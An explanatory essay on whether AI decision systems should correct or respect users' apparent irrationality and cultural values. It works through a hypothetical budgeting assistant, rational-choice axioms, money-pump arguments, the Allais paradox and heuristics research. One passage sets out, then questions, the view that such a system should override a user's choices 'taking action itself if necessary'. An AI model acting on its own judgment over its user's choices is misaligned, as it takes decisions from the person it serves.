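# Should AI decision systems correct or respect human irrationality and cultural differences in values?

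## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

A decision system is software that recommends, ranks, allocates or acts for people, such as a product feed, a program that sorts loan applications, or a language-model assistant with access to someone's bank account. Designers mostly build these systems to get people more of what they want at a lower cost. That is harder because people often choose in ways that break the formal rules of rational choice, and because people from different cultures want different things, some of which look wasteful to outsiders. In each case, the designer has to decide whether the system should correct the choice as a mistake or respect it as something the person wants.

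A hypothetical budgeting assistant manages one user's accounts, and its job is to improve her finances. She pays $130 a month for electricity, although another supplier would sell her the same electricity for $120. She keeps shares that she bought for $5,000, which are now worth $3,000 and still falling, because selling would feel like defeat. She sends relatives $800 of the $4,000 she takes home each month. Which of these three things should the assistant change?

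Most people will probably feel fairly sure about the electricity, much less sure about the gifts, and somewhere in between about the shares. It is harder to say what distinguishes the three habits, because they all cost her money and nobody forces any of them on her. Saying that the gifts express a value while the bill is a mistake only restates the judgment. Asking what is normal doesn't help much either, since giving away a fifth of one's income may be unusually generous in one family and a duty in another.

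### Preference, welfare and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. A revealed preference is the ranking that an observer infers from the person's choices. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. That definition is tempting for people who write software, because software can record choices but not mental states.

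The trouble is that choices have other causes besides preferences. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, list analytic errors, myopic impulses, inattention, passivity and misinformation. They cite four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after hiring, between 25 and 43 percent of employees had joined when staying out was the default, and between 86 and 96 percent when the company enrolled everyone who did not object. Anyone who reads both sets of figures as preferences has to conclude that a change of paperwork at least doubled the number of people who wanted to save. Hence the use of a stricter notion, the endorsed preference, which the person still holds after seeing its implications and thinking it over. (Philosophers and economists dispute whether there always is one to be found.)

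Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes views on which welfare is material well-being (food, shelter, health care), getting what one wishes for, or a state of mind such as happiness. The user's gifts lower her welfare on the material view, since she has $800 less to live on, but may well raise it on the second. The entry also cites a problem raised by the economist Amartya Sen. People's choices express their concern for others, for justice and for tradition as well as for their own good, so one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and the chooser's welfare.

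In decision theory, utility is a number assigned to each option so that the options a person prefers get higher numbers. It is not a measure of pleasure or profit. An ordinal utility records only the order of the options, while a cardinal utility also records the distances between them and is usually derived from preferences over lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Because the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, comparing one person's 3/4 with another's requires further assumptions.

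### The axioms, and what counts as an error

The rational-choice axioms are consistency conditions on preferences. The notation A ≼ B means that a person finds B at least as good as A. Three axioms matter most here.

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The user can say whether she would rather send $800 to her brother or put it towards a flat, or else that she finds the two equally good.
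- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. If she finds flats at least as good as cars and cars at least as good as holidays, she finds flats at least as good as holidays.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then for any C and any probability p, a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise is no better to her than one that yields B with probability p and C otherwise. If she would rather have $50 in cash than a $50 voucher, she would rather have a one-in-ten chance of the cash than a one-in-ten chance of the voucher, with nothing otherwise in both cases.

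John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that we can represent a person as maximising expected utility exactly when her preferences over lotteries satisfy these conditions and a more technical one called continuity. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. So a designer who gives a program a single expected-utility score to maximise for a user assumes, knowingly or not, that the user's preferences satisfy all these conditions.

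The axioms require less than the word "rational" suggests. Collins explains in *Rationality* that economists call preferences rational when they respect certain principles, and decisions can do that without being reasonable or self-interested. A woman who gives away a fifth of her income, or all of it, need not violate any axiom. The electricity bill taken alone doesn't violate one either, because transitivity and independence constrain how several preferences fit together. Completeness, however, is satisfied automatically if preference just is choice, because people must choose something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A log of choices then doesn't distinguish a user who is torn and picks at random from one with a firm view.

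A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of judgment or choice, such as the axioms or arithmetic. An error is a belief or choice that fails by the facts or by a standard the person accepts. A bias is therefore not necessarily an error, and people have long disputed whether breaking an axiom is in itself an error.

### Five explanations of one electricity bill

Suppose the user's supplier charges $10 a month plus 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rival charges $24 plus 12 cents. She uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month, so her bill is $130, and it would be $120 with the rival. Why does she stay?

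She may have a false belief, for instance that the rival's customers have more power cuts. Beshears and colleagues give an example with more money at stake. In surveys, workers on average rate their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified mutual fund, and some put all their retirement savings into their employer's stock. Anyone who holds a false belief like these could, in principle, drop it on learning the truth.

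Or she has all the facts she needs but fails to calculate. She has both electricity price lists in front of her, notices that $10 is less than $24, and stops without doing the multiplication.

A lapse of self-control is different again. She knows that switching would save money and intends to do it, but puts it off every evening. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, acting takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and the person gives everything in the future half the weight she gives the present. When she plans ahead, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so acting is worth −(1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 6) = +1. When the evening comes, the effort is immediate, so acting is worth −4 + (1/2 × 6) = −1. She therefore plans to switch and never does, even though she knows at each moment what she prefers.

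Preferences are inconsistent, as the term is used here, when they conflict at a single moment. Suppose a third supplier sells only wind power. Offered two suppliers at a time, she prefers the cheap supplier to her own, the wind supplier to the cheap one, and her own to the wind supplier. Whichever contract the assistant picks, she prefers another. But a pattern may look inconsistent only because it hasn't been fully described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes the apple when there is an orange as well. Her view of apples is the same in both cases, but she is polite and does not want to take the last piece of fruit.

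Finally, she may have an unusual but stable value. Her supplier is the town's own utility, where her father worked for thirty years, and she is glad to pay an extra $10 a month to remain a customer. She says this with both bills in front of her and again six months later, so the assistant has no mistake to correct.

All five produce the same line on her bank statement. The same problem arises in real electricity markets. Texas lets households choose their supplier, and according to Hortaçsu, most stayed with the incumbent even though switching to a new entrant would have cut their bills by around 8 percent. *Power to Choose?* (Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller, 2015) used a statistical model to divide this inertia between inattention and a brand advantage, meaning extra value that customers attach to the old company. It found that households rarely looked for alternatives, and favoured the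 incumbent when they did. This division doesn't settle whether a customer favours the brand out of loyalty or out of a false belief about its reliability.

Saving shows the same ambiguity. A household that saves little may care little about its future and forecast its health costs correctly, or it may care a great deal about its future but underestimate those costs. Beshears and colleagues concede that it is hard for a social scientist to know which explanation is right.

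The user's shares are a harder case than the bill because her reason for keeping them fits several explanations. She may believe the price will recover. She may have decided three times to sell and backed out each time. She may be unwilling to buy these shares if given $3,000 in cash, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them if trading is free. Or avoiding the feeling of defeat may matter to her, much as manners matter to the guest, and she is willing to give up money to avoid it.

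### Why efficiency does not decide the matter

Efficiency means getting as much as possible of whatever one counts as valuable. In the most cautious version, Pareto efficiency, nobody can gain without someone else losing. Both definitions depend on what someone decides to count as a gain, so a designer can't avoid questions about values by telling the system to be efficient.

Suppose the user values sending the $800 to relatives as much as she would value spending $1,000 on herself. If the assistant stops the payments, she gains $800 to spend but loses something she values at $1,000.

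| What one counts | Effect on the user | Effect on the relatives | Result of stopping the gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own spending | +$800 | left out | gain of $800 |
| Her spending and theirs | +$800 | −$800 | no change in the total |
| Everything she cares about | −$200 | left out | loss of $200 |
| Everything she cares about, and their spending | −$200 | −$800 | loss for everyone |

The incomes and the payments are the same in every row. What varies is the preference that the designer has decided to count, and the best course of action varies with it. Even the Pareto test gives way. On the second row neither course is a Pareto improvement on the other, since somebody loses whichever way one moves. On the fourth row stopping the gifts makes everyone worse off, and only the arrangement with the gifts is Pareto efficient. (The second row also adds her dollars to theirs as if a dollar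 were worth the same to each, which is one of those further assumptions about comparing people.)

Economists have had a version of this argument about Christmas presents. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) surveyed Yale undergraduates about the presents they had received. In one survey, 86 students estimated that their givers had spent $438 on average, but would themselves have paid only $313 for the same presents, "apart from any sentimental value". In another, 58 students estimated the cost at $509 and would have accepted $462 in cash instead. He concluded that holiday giving destroys between 10 percent and a third of the value of the gifts. Waldfogel left out the givers' pleasure, but argued that there is still a loss if another present at the same price would have pleased the giver equally and the recipient more.

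His criticism doesn't apply to cash, because recipients can buy what they like with it. In an interview for PBS's *The Economics of Wasteful Spending*, he said that when he gives someone a dollar, he loses it and they gain it, so there is no deadweight loss. By that measure the user's transfers waste nothing, but a budgeting assistant that measures only her own balance would count the whole $800 as a loss.

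Other researchers repeated the exercise and got very different answers, which Principe and Eisenhauer (2009) review in *Gift-giving and deadweight loss*. Solnick and Hemenway found that recipients valued their gifts at 2.14 times the estimated cost, while List and Shogren, who used an auction, found 1.21 to 1.35 times. Some of the gap came from wording. Ruffle and Tykocinski found that people name larger sums when asked how much cash would make them "equally happy" than when asked about "indifference". Principe and Eisenhauer had their own students look up the actual prices and found an average loss of a little over 7 percent on gifts other than cash and gift cards.

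If the user sent her relatives $800 worth of goods, Waldfogel's average for non-cash gifts in the second survey (83.9 percent of cost) would make them worth $671 to the family, while Solnick and Hemenway's ratio would make them worth $1,712. These ratios come from holiday presents and can't be applied to family support with any confidence. But the estimates differ this much even though respondents in both studies were told to ignore sentiment, and in a family that lives on such transfers, affection and duty may be the main reasons for sending them. Likewise, the $10 on the electricity bill is waste if only the electricity counts, but it pays for something she wants if her attachment to the town's utility counts too.

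### Three answers

One answer is that AI systems should correct irrationality. People who misjudge, procrastinate or contradict themselves lose things they want, and a system that can prevent this should do so, taking action itself if necessary.

Another answer is that the system should respect a person's choices, because she knows her own life and has to live with the result. On this view, the system should carry out her choices as she makes them and at most supply information, even where the choices look foolish or foreign to the people who built it.

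A third answer is to decide case by case. The system corrects a choice that is mistaken on the facts or by a standard the user accepts, and otherwise leaves it alone. In this case, the assistant might offer to switch her supplier, ask her about the shares, and keep quiet about the gifts. That probably matches most people's first reaction. It also requires the most of the system, because the system has to know why she pays $130, which it wouldn't need to know if it corrected everything or respected everything.

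## When is breaking an axiom of rational choice an error?

To decide case by case, a system needs a test for error. A program could check a log of choices against the axioms without knowing the person's reasons, but this would be a test for error only if breaking an axiom can be shown to be a mistake. Most arguments for this try to show that a person who breaks the axiom does badly by her own standards, so that a designer could correct her without imposing anyone else's. These arguments work better for some axioms than for others.

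### Transitivity and the money pump

The customer with circular preferences among three electricity suppliers prefers her own supplier (A) to the wind supplier (B), B to the cheap supplier (C), and C to A. Suppose she would pay $1 to switch to any supplier she prefers. A salesman offers her C in place of A, and she pays $1. She then pays him another $1 to switch from C to B, and a third to switch from B to A. She is back with her original supplier but $3 poorer, and the salesman can repeat the cycle.

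Since the 1950s, decision theorists have used the money pump to argue that people with cyclical preferences are open to exploitation, and that this shows they are irrational. Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both claims.

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a long defence of the axioms, that she could not escape by refusing to pay for swaps. In his view, anyone who really prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would give up some sum, perhaps a penny, to get it.

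Foresight is a better escape. In the story, she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three are coming, she can reason backwards. Once she holds B, she will pay to get A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A and $3 less. She would rather have C and $1 less, so she takes the first offer and declines the second. She has then paid $1 for a supplier she prefers to her old one, so nobody has exploited her.

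Gustafsson accepts this reply and changes the order of the offers. The salesman first asks for $1 to go away. If she refuses, he will offer her B in place of A at no charge, and if she refuses that too, C in place of A. She knows all this in advance. At the last stage she would accept C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. So refusing to pay the $1 means ending up with B, and she would rather have A, even at a cost of $1. She therefore pays $1 to keep A, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

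She could plan to say no three times and stick to the plan, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Gustafsson examines six versions of it. If she still prefers C when the last offer comes, sticking to the plan means taking what she likes less. If making the plan has changed her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which doesn't defend them. Or she may care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational once the reasons for the plan have lapsed, because what she could have had earlier is a sunk cost.

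This last objection seems the weakest of the three. It relies on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any moment depends only on what the person can still get. Someone who thinks she owes something to her earlier decisions will reject this principle, and it is hard to see how that would make her inconsistent.

A different worry about the second step is that most people never meet such a salesman. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Laibson and Yariv that competitive markets drive such traders out. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to meet, and adds that he isn't trying to show that cyclical preferences are likely to have bad effects. That is a reasonable position for a theory of rationality, but a budgeting assistant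 has to decide whether to interfere, and for that decision it matters a good deal whether the customer is losing money.

The money-pump argument also doesn't cover every violation of transitivity. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. He cares only about taste, so he is indifferent between one and two and between two and three. His preferences violate transitivity, but they contain no cycle of strict preferences for a salesman to exploit. One way to repair the argument is to let a die decide how much sugar goes into each of three cups.

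| | Roll of 1 | Roll of 2 or 3 | Roll of 4, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup X | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Cup Y | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Cup Z | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

He is indifferent between X and Y on the first two columns and prefers X on the third. So X is at least as good as Y whatever the die shows, and sometimes better, which means he should prefer X. By the same reasoning, he should prefer Y to Z and Z to X. He now has a strict cycle of preferences, which the salesman can exploit. This repair needs the extra premise that one should prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better, which few people would want to deny.

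Some philosophers reject transitivity more directly. Suppose that speed stands out when someone compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C. Because each judgment concerns a different quality, she might reasonably prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to Larry Temkin. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. On his view, a fully described car can't become more or less desirable depending on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes something about the car that matters to her, the description should include that change. Expanding the description this way is more troublesome than it looks, as the apple example below shows.

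### Independence and the Allais problem

At a colloquium in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais and the American statistician Leonard Savage disagreed about the independence axiom. Allais had devised a pair of choices that many people make but no expected-utility maximiser could. Savage's version uses the following gambles, whose figures also appear in a dictionary entry, *Allais paradox*. Each gamble is equivalent to drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets.

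| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, since it makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. Let u be such a person's utility function, with u($0) = 0, since the zero point is arbitrary. If she maximises expected utility, her first choice implies

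u($500,000) > 0.10u($2,500,000) + 0.89u($500,000).

Subtracting 0.89u($500,000) from both sides gives

0.11u($500,000) > 0.10u($2,500,000).

Her second choice implies

0.10u($2,500,000) > 0.11u($500,000).

These can't both be true, whatever numbers u assigns to the prizes, so the contradiction remains even if she is cautious or the second million means less to her than the first.

Savage himself first felt drawn to Gambles 1 and 4. In a passage from 1954, Savage, in *Allais's paradox* (reprinted in 2016), grants that introspection about such cases seems to count against his own theory. Then he looked at the gambles in the form of the table. If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, it makes no difference whether he holds Gamble 1 or 2, or whether he holds Gamble 3 or 4. So only tickets 1 to 11 should matter, and on those tickets Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble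 4. He still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, so he switched to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had "corrected an error". (Experimenters have since asked whether other people revise their choices as he did.)

Allais thought the error was in the axiom. According to *A Million for Sure*, he explained the choices by a preference for security that becomes strong near certainty, and held that people accept the axiom only because they don't see everything it implies. He has a point against Savage's table, because the last column, though the same for Gambles 1 and 2, is also what makes Gamble 1 a certainty. Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 raises the chance of getting nothing from 0 to 1 percent, while moving from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 raises it from 89 to 90 percent. Independence requires her to give these two increases the same weight. Getting nothing may also feel much worse after turning down a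 sure $500,000 than after taking a long shot.

Is there a consistent rule that permits both choices, or only a feeling in favour of them? The philosopher Lara Buchak (2013) provides a rule. On her theory, a person starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, from worst to best, the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

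u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

where p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, p₃ the chance of getting x₃ or better, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of any improvement that she can't be sure of. Suppose that u($500,000) = 1 and u($2,500,000) = 2. Then the four gambles come out as follows:

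- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, since there is no intermediate prize

She chooses Gambles 1 and 4, as Allais's subjects do. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utility function would choose Gambles 2 and 4. Buchak's theory still rules out some choices. It keeps essentially all of Savage's axioms and weakens only the one that corresponds to independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

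Bottomley and Williamson (2024) criticise how her theory treats randomising. The same cautious person is indifferent between a sure prize with a utility of 0.25 and an even chance of a prize with a utility of 1, because 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. If a coin toss determines which she gets, she has a one-in-four chance of nothing, a one-in-two chance of 0.25 and a one-in-four chance of 1, which is worth 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.1875 to her. She would therefore give something up to avoid a coin toss between two options she values equally. That seems odd, and Bottomley and Williamson defend a rival theory that accommodates Allais's choices without this result.

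Gustafsson's more basic objection is that people who break independence also face money pumps. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of getting her the coin toss, and so a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. A dealer offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses and the ticket wins, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss, and she knows she will accept. Refusing would therefore turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less, so she pays $1 to keep a ticket she already owned. A more elaborate version applies to people who make Allais's choices.

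She is paying to stop her later self from choosing the safe option, much as some people accept a lower interest rate on a savings account that they can't withdraw from early. Gustafsson agrees that the payment makes sense given her preferences, but takes that as evidence against the preferences. Someone who cares about the overall pattern of risks, and not only about each outcome multiplied by its chance, may think it worth paying an occasional dollar to get the pattern they prefer. The case for calling her mistaken is weaker than for the customer with three suppliers, because she can state a rule that her choices follow and explain why she cares about what it measures.

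### Completeness and options that resist comparison

Unlike the other two axioms, completeness can be broken by having no preference at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise how AI researchers use preferences, give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose she thinks about it for months and prefers neither.

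Perhaps she finds the two equally good, which completeness allows. We can test this by adding $100 a year to her income in the second country. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra $100 would make her prefer to move. But she is as torn as before. So she didn't find them equal, and since she didn't prefer either, she has no ranking of the two.

This is the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated such resistance to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable options, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang thinks the same kind of case shows that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't cover every possibility. In her view, the options may still be comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

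The emigrant may have a ranking but not know it, because she can't foresee how either life will go. One life may be better by her own standards, and $100 is too little to make a noticeable difference given everything she doesn't know. This explanation is less convincing for a choice between an apple and an orange. A person who knows perfectly well how both taste may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the apple is made very slightly sweeter.

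Economists who equate preference with choice may reply that she must still choose, and that boarding the plane or staying will reveal her preference. She does have to act, but treating her choice as a ranking can make her look inconsistent. Suppose she is torn and picks moving over staying. In another year the offer comes with the extra $100, she is still torn, and she picks staying. She also prefers moving with the $100 to moving without it. An observer who reads every choice as a preference must conclude that she prefers moving to staying, staying to moving with $100, and moving with $100 to moving. These preferences form a cycle, so she appears to violate transitivity, but only because the observer assumed completeness and mistook her lack of preference for a ranking.

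A salesman might exploit her by getting her to swap staying for moving, and then moving for staying with $100 less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. Gustafsson thinks this money pump is a poor scheme for an exploiter, since she could just as well have declined either swap, and builds a longer one that forces her to pay if she also takes sensible precautions against her own later choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, citing work by Thornley and by Petersen, that a person can avoid such traps by never accepting an offer she likes less than something she has already turned down. Having given up staying, she then won't accept staying with $100 less.

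Gustafsson would object that the earlier option is gone and should no longer count. This objection again assumes decision-tree separability. But the rule requires less of her than resolute choice required of the customer with cyclic preferences. She never has to choose against a preference, because she has none between the two remaining options. She only uses her history to choose between them, which does not seem irrational.

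Many decision theorists accept that rationality doesn't require completeness. They ask instead that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that a person could fill in the gaps without creating a cycle or breaking another required condition. A program that scores every option with one utility number can't represent a gap like the emigrant's, and will fill it with whatever its scores imply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a system might then steer people into the careers it ranks highest before they have formed a preference themselves.

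### The last apple and the price of consistency

The polite dinner guest who declines the last apple is Amartya Sen's example. Her choices look contradictory when they are listed without her reasons. She chooses nothing from {apple, nothing} but the apple from {apple, orange, nothing}, so adding an orange she doesn't want seems to make her prefer the apple to nothing. Economists call this menu dependence, because her choice between two options depends on what else is on the menu.

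A better description of the options removes the contradiction. She ranks taking an apple and leaving something for others above taking no fruit, and taking no fruit above taking the last piece, which is a transitive ordering.

The same treatment works for Allais's choices. Broome suggests that getting nothing after turning down a sure prize may be a different outcome from getting nothing after a long shot. Give the first of these a utility of −d, where d measures the extra regret. Choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 then requires only that

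0.11u($500,000) > 0.10u($2,500,000) − 0.01d,

which no longer conflicts with choosing Gamble 4. The regret has to be large, though. If the bigger prize is worth twice as much to her as the smaller one, so that u($500,000) = 1 and u($2,500,000) = 2, then d must be more than 9. Her regret at missing the sure $500,000 would have to be over nine times as bad as getting $500,000 is good. If the bigger prize is worth only 1.2 times as much, d need only exceed 1.

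But if an observer may always redescribe the options, any set of choices can be made consistent. In the example of the three electricity suppliers, the observer could treat "her own supplier when the alternative is wind" and "her own supplier when the alternative is cheap" as different options, and split the other two suppliers in the same way. Her three choices would then involve six options, each appearing in only one choice. Transitivity applies only to comparisons that share an option, so her choices would no longer violate it. The same method would remove any other cycle.

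Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint about utility functions. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, an observer could suppose that she likes apples more, or could equally give her a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. So an observer can infer very little from expected utility theory alone about what someone wants or will do next.

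There has to be some limit on redescribing outcomes. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. In his example, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He has the last preference because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson allows him to care about cowardice but not about the mere fact that mountaineering was an option. This seems sensible, and by the same test the dinner guest presumably isn't making an error either, since she cares about manners.

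The axioms looked attractive as a test because a program could apply them without judging anyone's reasons. Gustafsson's rule, however, requires a judgment about whether it is reasonable to care about leaving the last piece of fruit, about regret, or about not being the sort of person who abandons the town's own utility. A designer who has never heard of the custom about the last apple will think the guest is inconsistent, while one who shares the custom will see nothing to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes another response, which is to allow any description and treat the theory as a way of organising a person's beliefs and desires, so that it is no longer a standard anyone could fail to meet.

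### Which choice should change?

Suppose the designer has settled on a description of the options and a conflict remains. Savage's case is about as favourable to correction as one could hope for, because he agreed with the axiom, saw the conflict himself and wanted to remove it. He did so by switching from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, but he could instead have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The first switch is consistent for a person if their 0.11u($500,000) is greater than their 0.10u($2,500,000), and the second if it is smaller. Savage chose the first because, after looking at the table, he still preferred Gamble 1 but no longer preferred Gamble 4. He learned this by thinking about the gambles, since the axiom allows either switch.

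It may not be clear which principle someone has broken. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes shifting the dispute between Allais and Savage from the independence axiom to transitivity and the reduction principle. Under the reduction principle, preferences between uncertain options should depend only on the odds of each outcome, so someone who rejects it may care which lottery tickets win as well as how many.

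The customer with three suppliers has three ways out, since reversing any one of her preferences breaks the cycle:

| Preference that she reverses | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Her own supplier over wind | Wind, cheap, own |
| Wind over cheap | Cheap, own, wind |
| Cheap over her own | Own, wind, cheap |

Each way of repairing the cycle ranks a different supplier first. An assistant that notices the cycle has good reason to tell her about it. If it repairs the cycle itself, it is choosing her electricity supplier for her, and transitivity gives it no reason to pick one over another.

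## Can a biased rule be the better one when time and information are limited?

The axioms test whether a person's choices are consistent. A designer could instead ask how well that person's habits work. People usually have to decide before they have all the facts, and they have other things to do with their time, so a rule of thumb that ignores most of the information might serve them better than a careful calculation.

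Two research programmes defend apparently irrational habits as reasonable responses to limited time and information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators study ecological rationality, the fit between a simple rule and the environment in which someone uses it. They argue that simple rules often predict better than complicated ones. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths study resource rationality, the best use of limited time and brainpower. On their account, a simple rule may well predict worse but save enough effort to be worth using. The difference matters for a computer because it can calculate easily but may have no more data than its user.

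### How a biased rule can predict better

Statisticians use the word "bias" more narrowly than psychologists do. Imagine that a prediction rule learns from many different samples of data. Its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance measures how much its predictions jump around from one sample to the next. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, start from a standard result that combines the two:

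expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose the budgeting assistant has to predict how much electricity the user will use next month. Each month she is equally likely to use 700 or 900 kilowatt-hours, so her average is 800, but the assistant doesn't know this. One rule predicts whatever she used last month. Another ignores her records and always predicts 760, the average for her street.

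| Rule | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's figure | 0 | 100² = 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Street average | 40² = 1,600 | 0 | 10,000 | 11,600 |

The first rule is right on average but does much worse, because one month's random variation carries over into its prediction for the next. If the assistant averages n months of records, the variance falls to 10,000/n. The biased rule is better until the assistant has seven months of data, when that variance drops below 1,600.

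Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, gave the best predictions for other days. Engineers use this effect in ridge regression, a common statistical method that shrinks the weights on the predictors, which adds bias but can reduce variance by more.

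### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer's best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The person goes through a list of yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team, starting with the most reliable. She stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, picks the city with the "yes", and ignores everything else she knows. A cue's reliability, or validity, is how often it gives the correct answer when the two cities differ on it. If only one city has a team in 50 of the pairs, and that city is the larger one in 45 of them, the soccer cue's validity is 0.9.

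Gigerenzer and Brighton report 20 comparisons of take-the-best with two other methods, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The other methods were multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight, and tallying, which counts the cues on each side without weighting them. Each method learned from one part of the data and then made predictions about the rest. Regression best fit the data it had learned from, but its predictions were the worst on average. Take-the-best predicted best, although it looked up an average of only 2.4 cues per question, against 7.7 for the others. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

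Other psychologists have disputed how widely this holds. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other complex methods. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that the test included cities the methods had already learned from, which rewards memorising. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

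The rule's advantage seems to come from ignoring how the cues overlap. A more elaborate version accounts for the overlap by ranking each cue by how reliable it is in the cases that earlier cues failed to decide. On the city problem, this version was only as accurate as the complex methods. With few observations, the estimates of overlap are so unreliable that using them reduces accuracy.

These contests between procedures on a computer show that someone who followed take-the-best would often do well, but not that a person who looks irrational is following a rule of this kind. The rule also works only if someone has put the cues in a sensible order, and that order reflects a lot of knowledge about cities.

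### Splitting savings equally

Suppose the user divides her retirement savings equally among the funds her employer offers. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for working out how to choose an optimal portfolio, did the same with his own retirement savings, although the rule looks naive because it ignores how the funds have performed.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split with 14 optimising models on seven sets of investment data. As Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the design, each model used ten years of past returns to choose a portfolio for the following month. The researchers then moved the ten-year window forward by a month and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. They scored the portfolios on three measures:

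- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe investment divided by the variability of returns
- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio
- turnover, which is the amount of trading the strategy requires

None of the 14 models consistently beat the equal split on any of the three measures. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's ranking of all 15 strategies, the equal split came first on certainty-equivalent return, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

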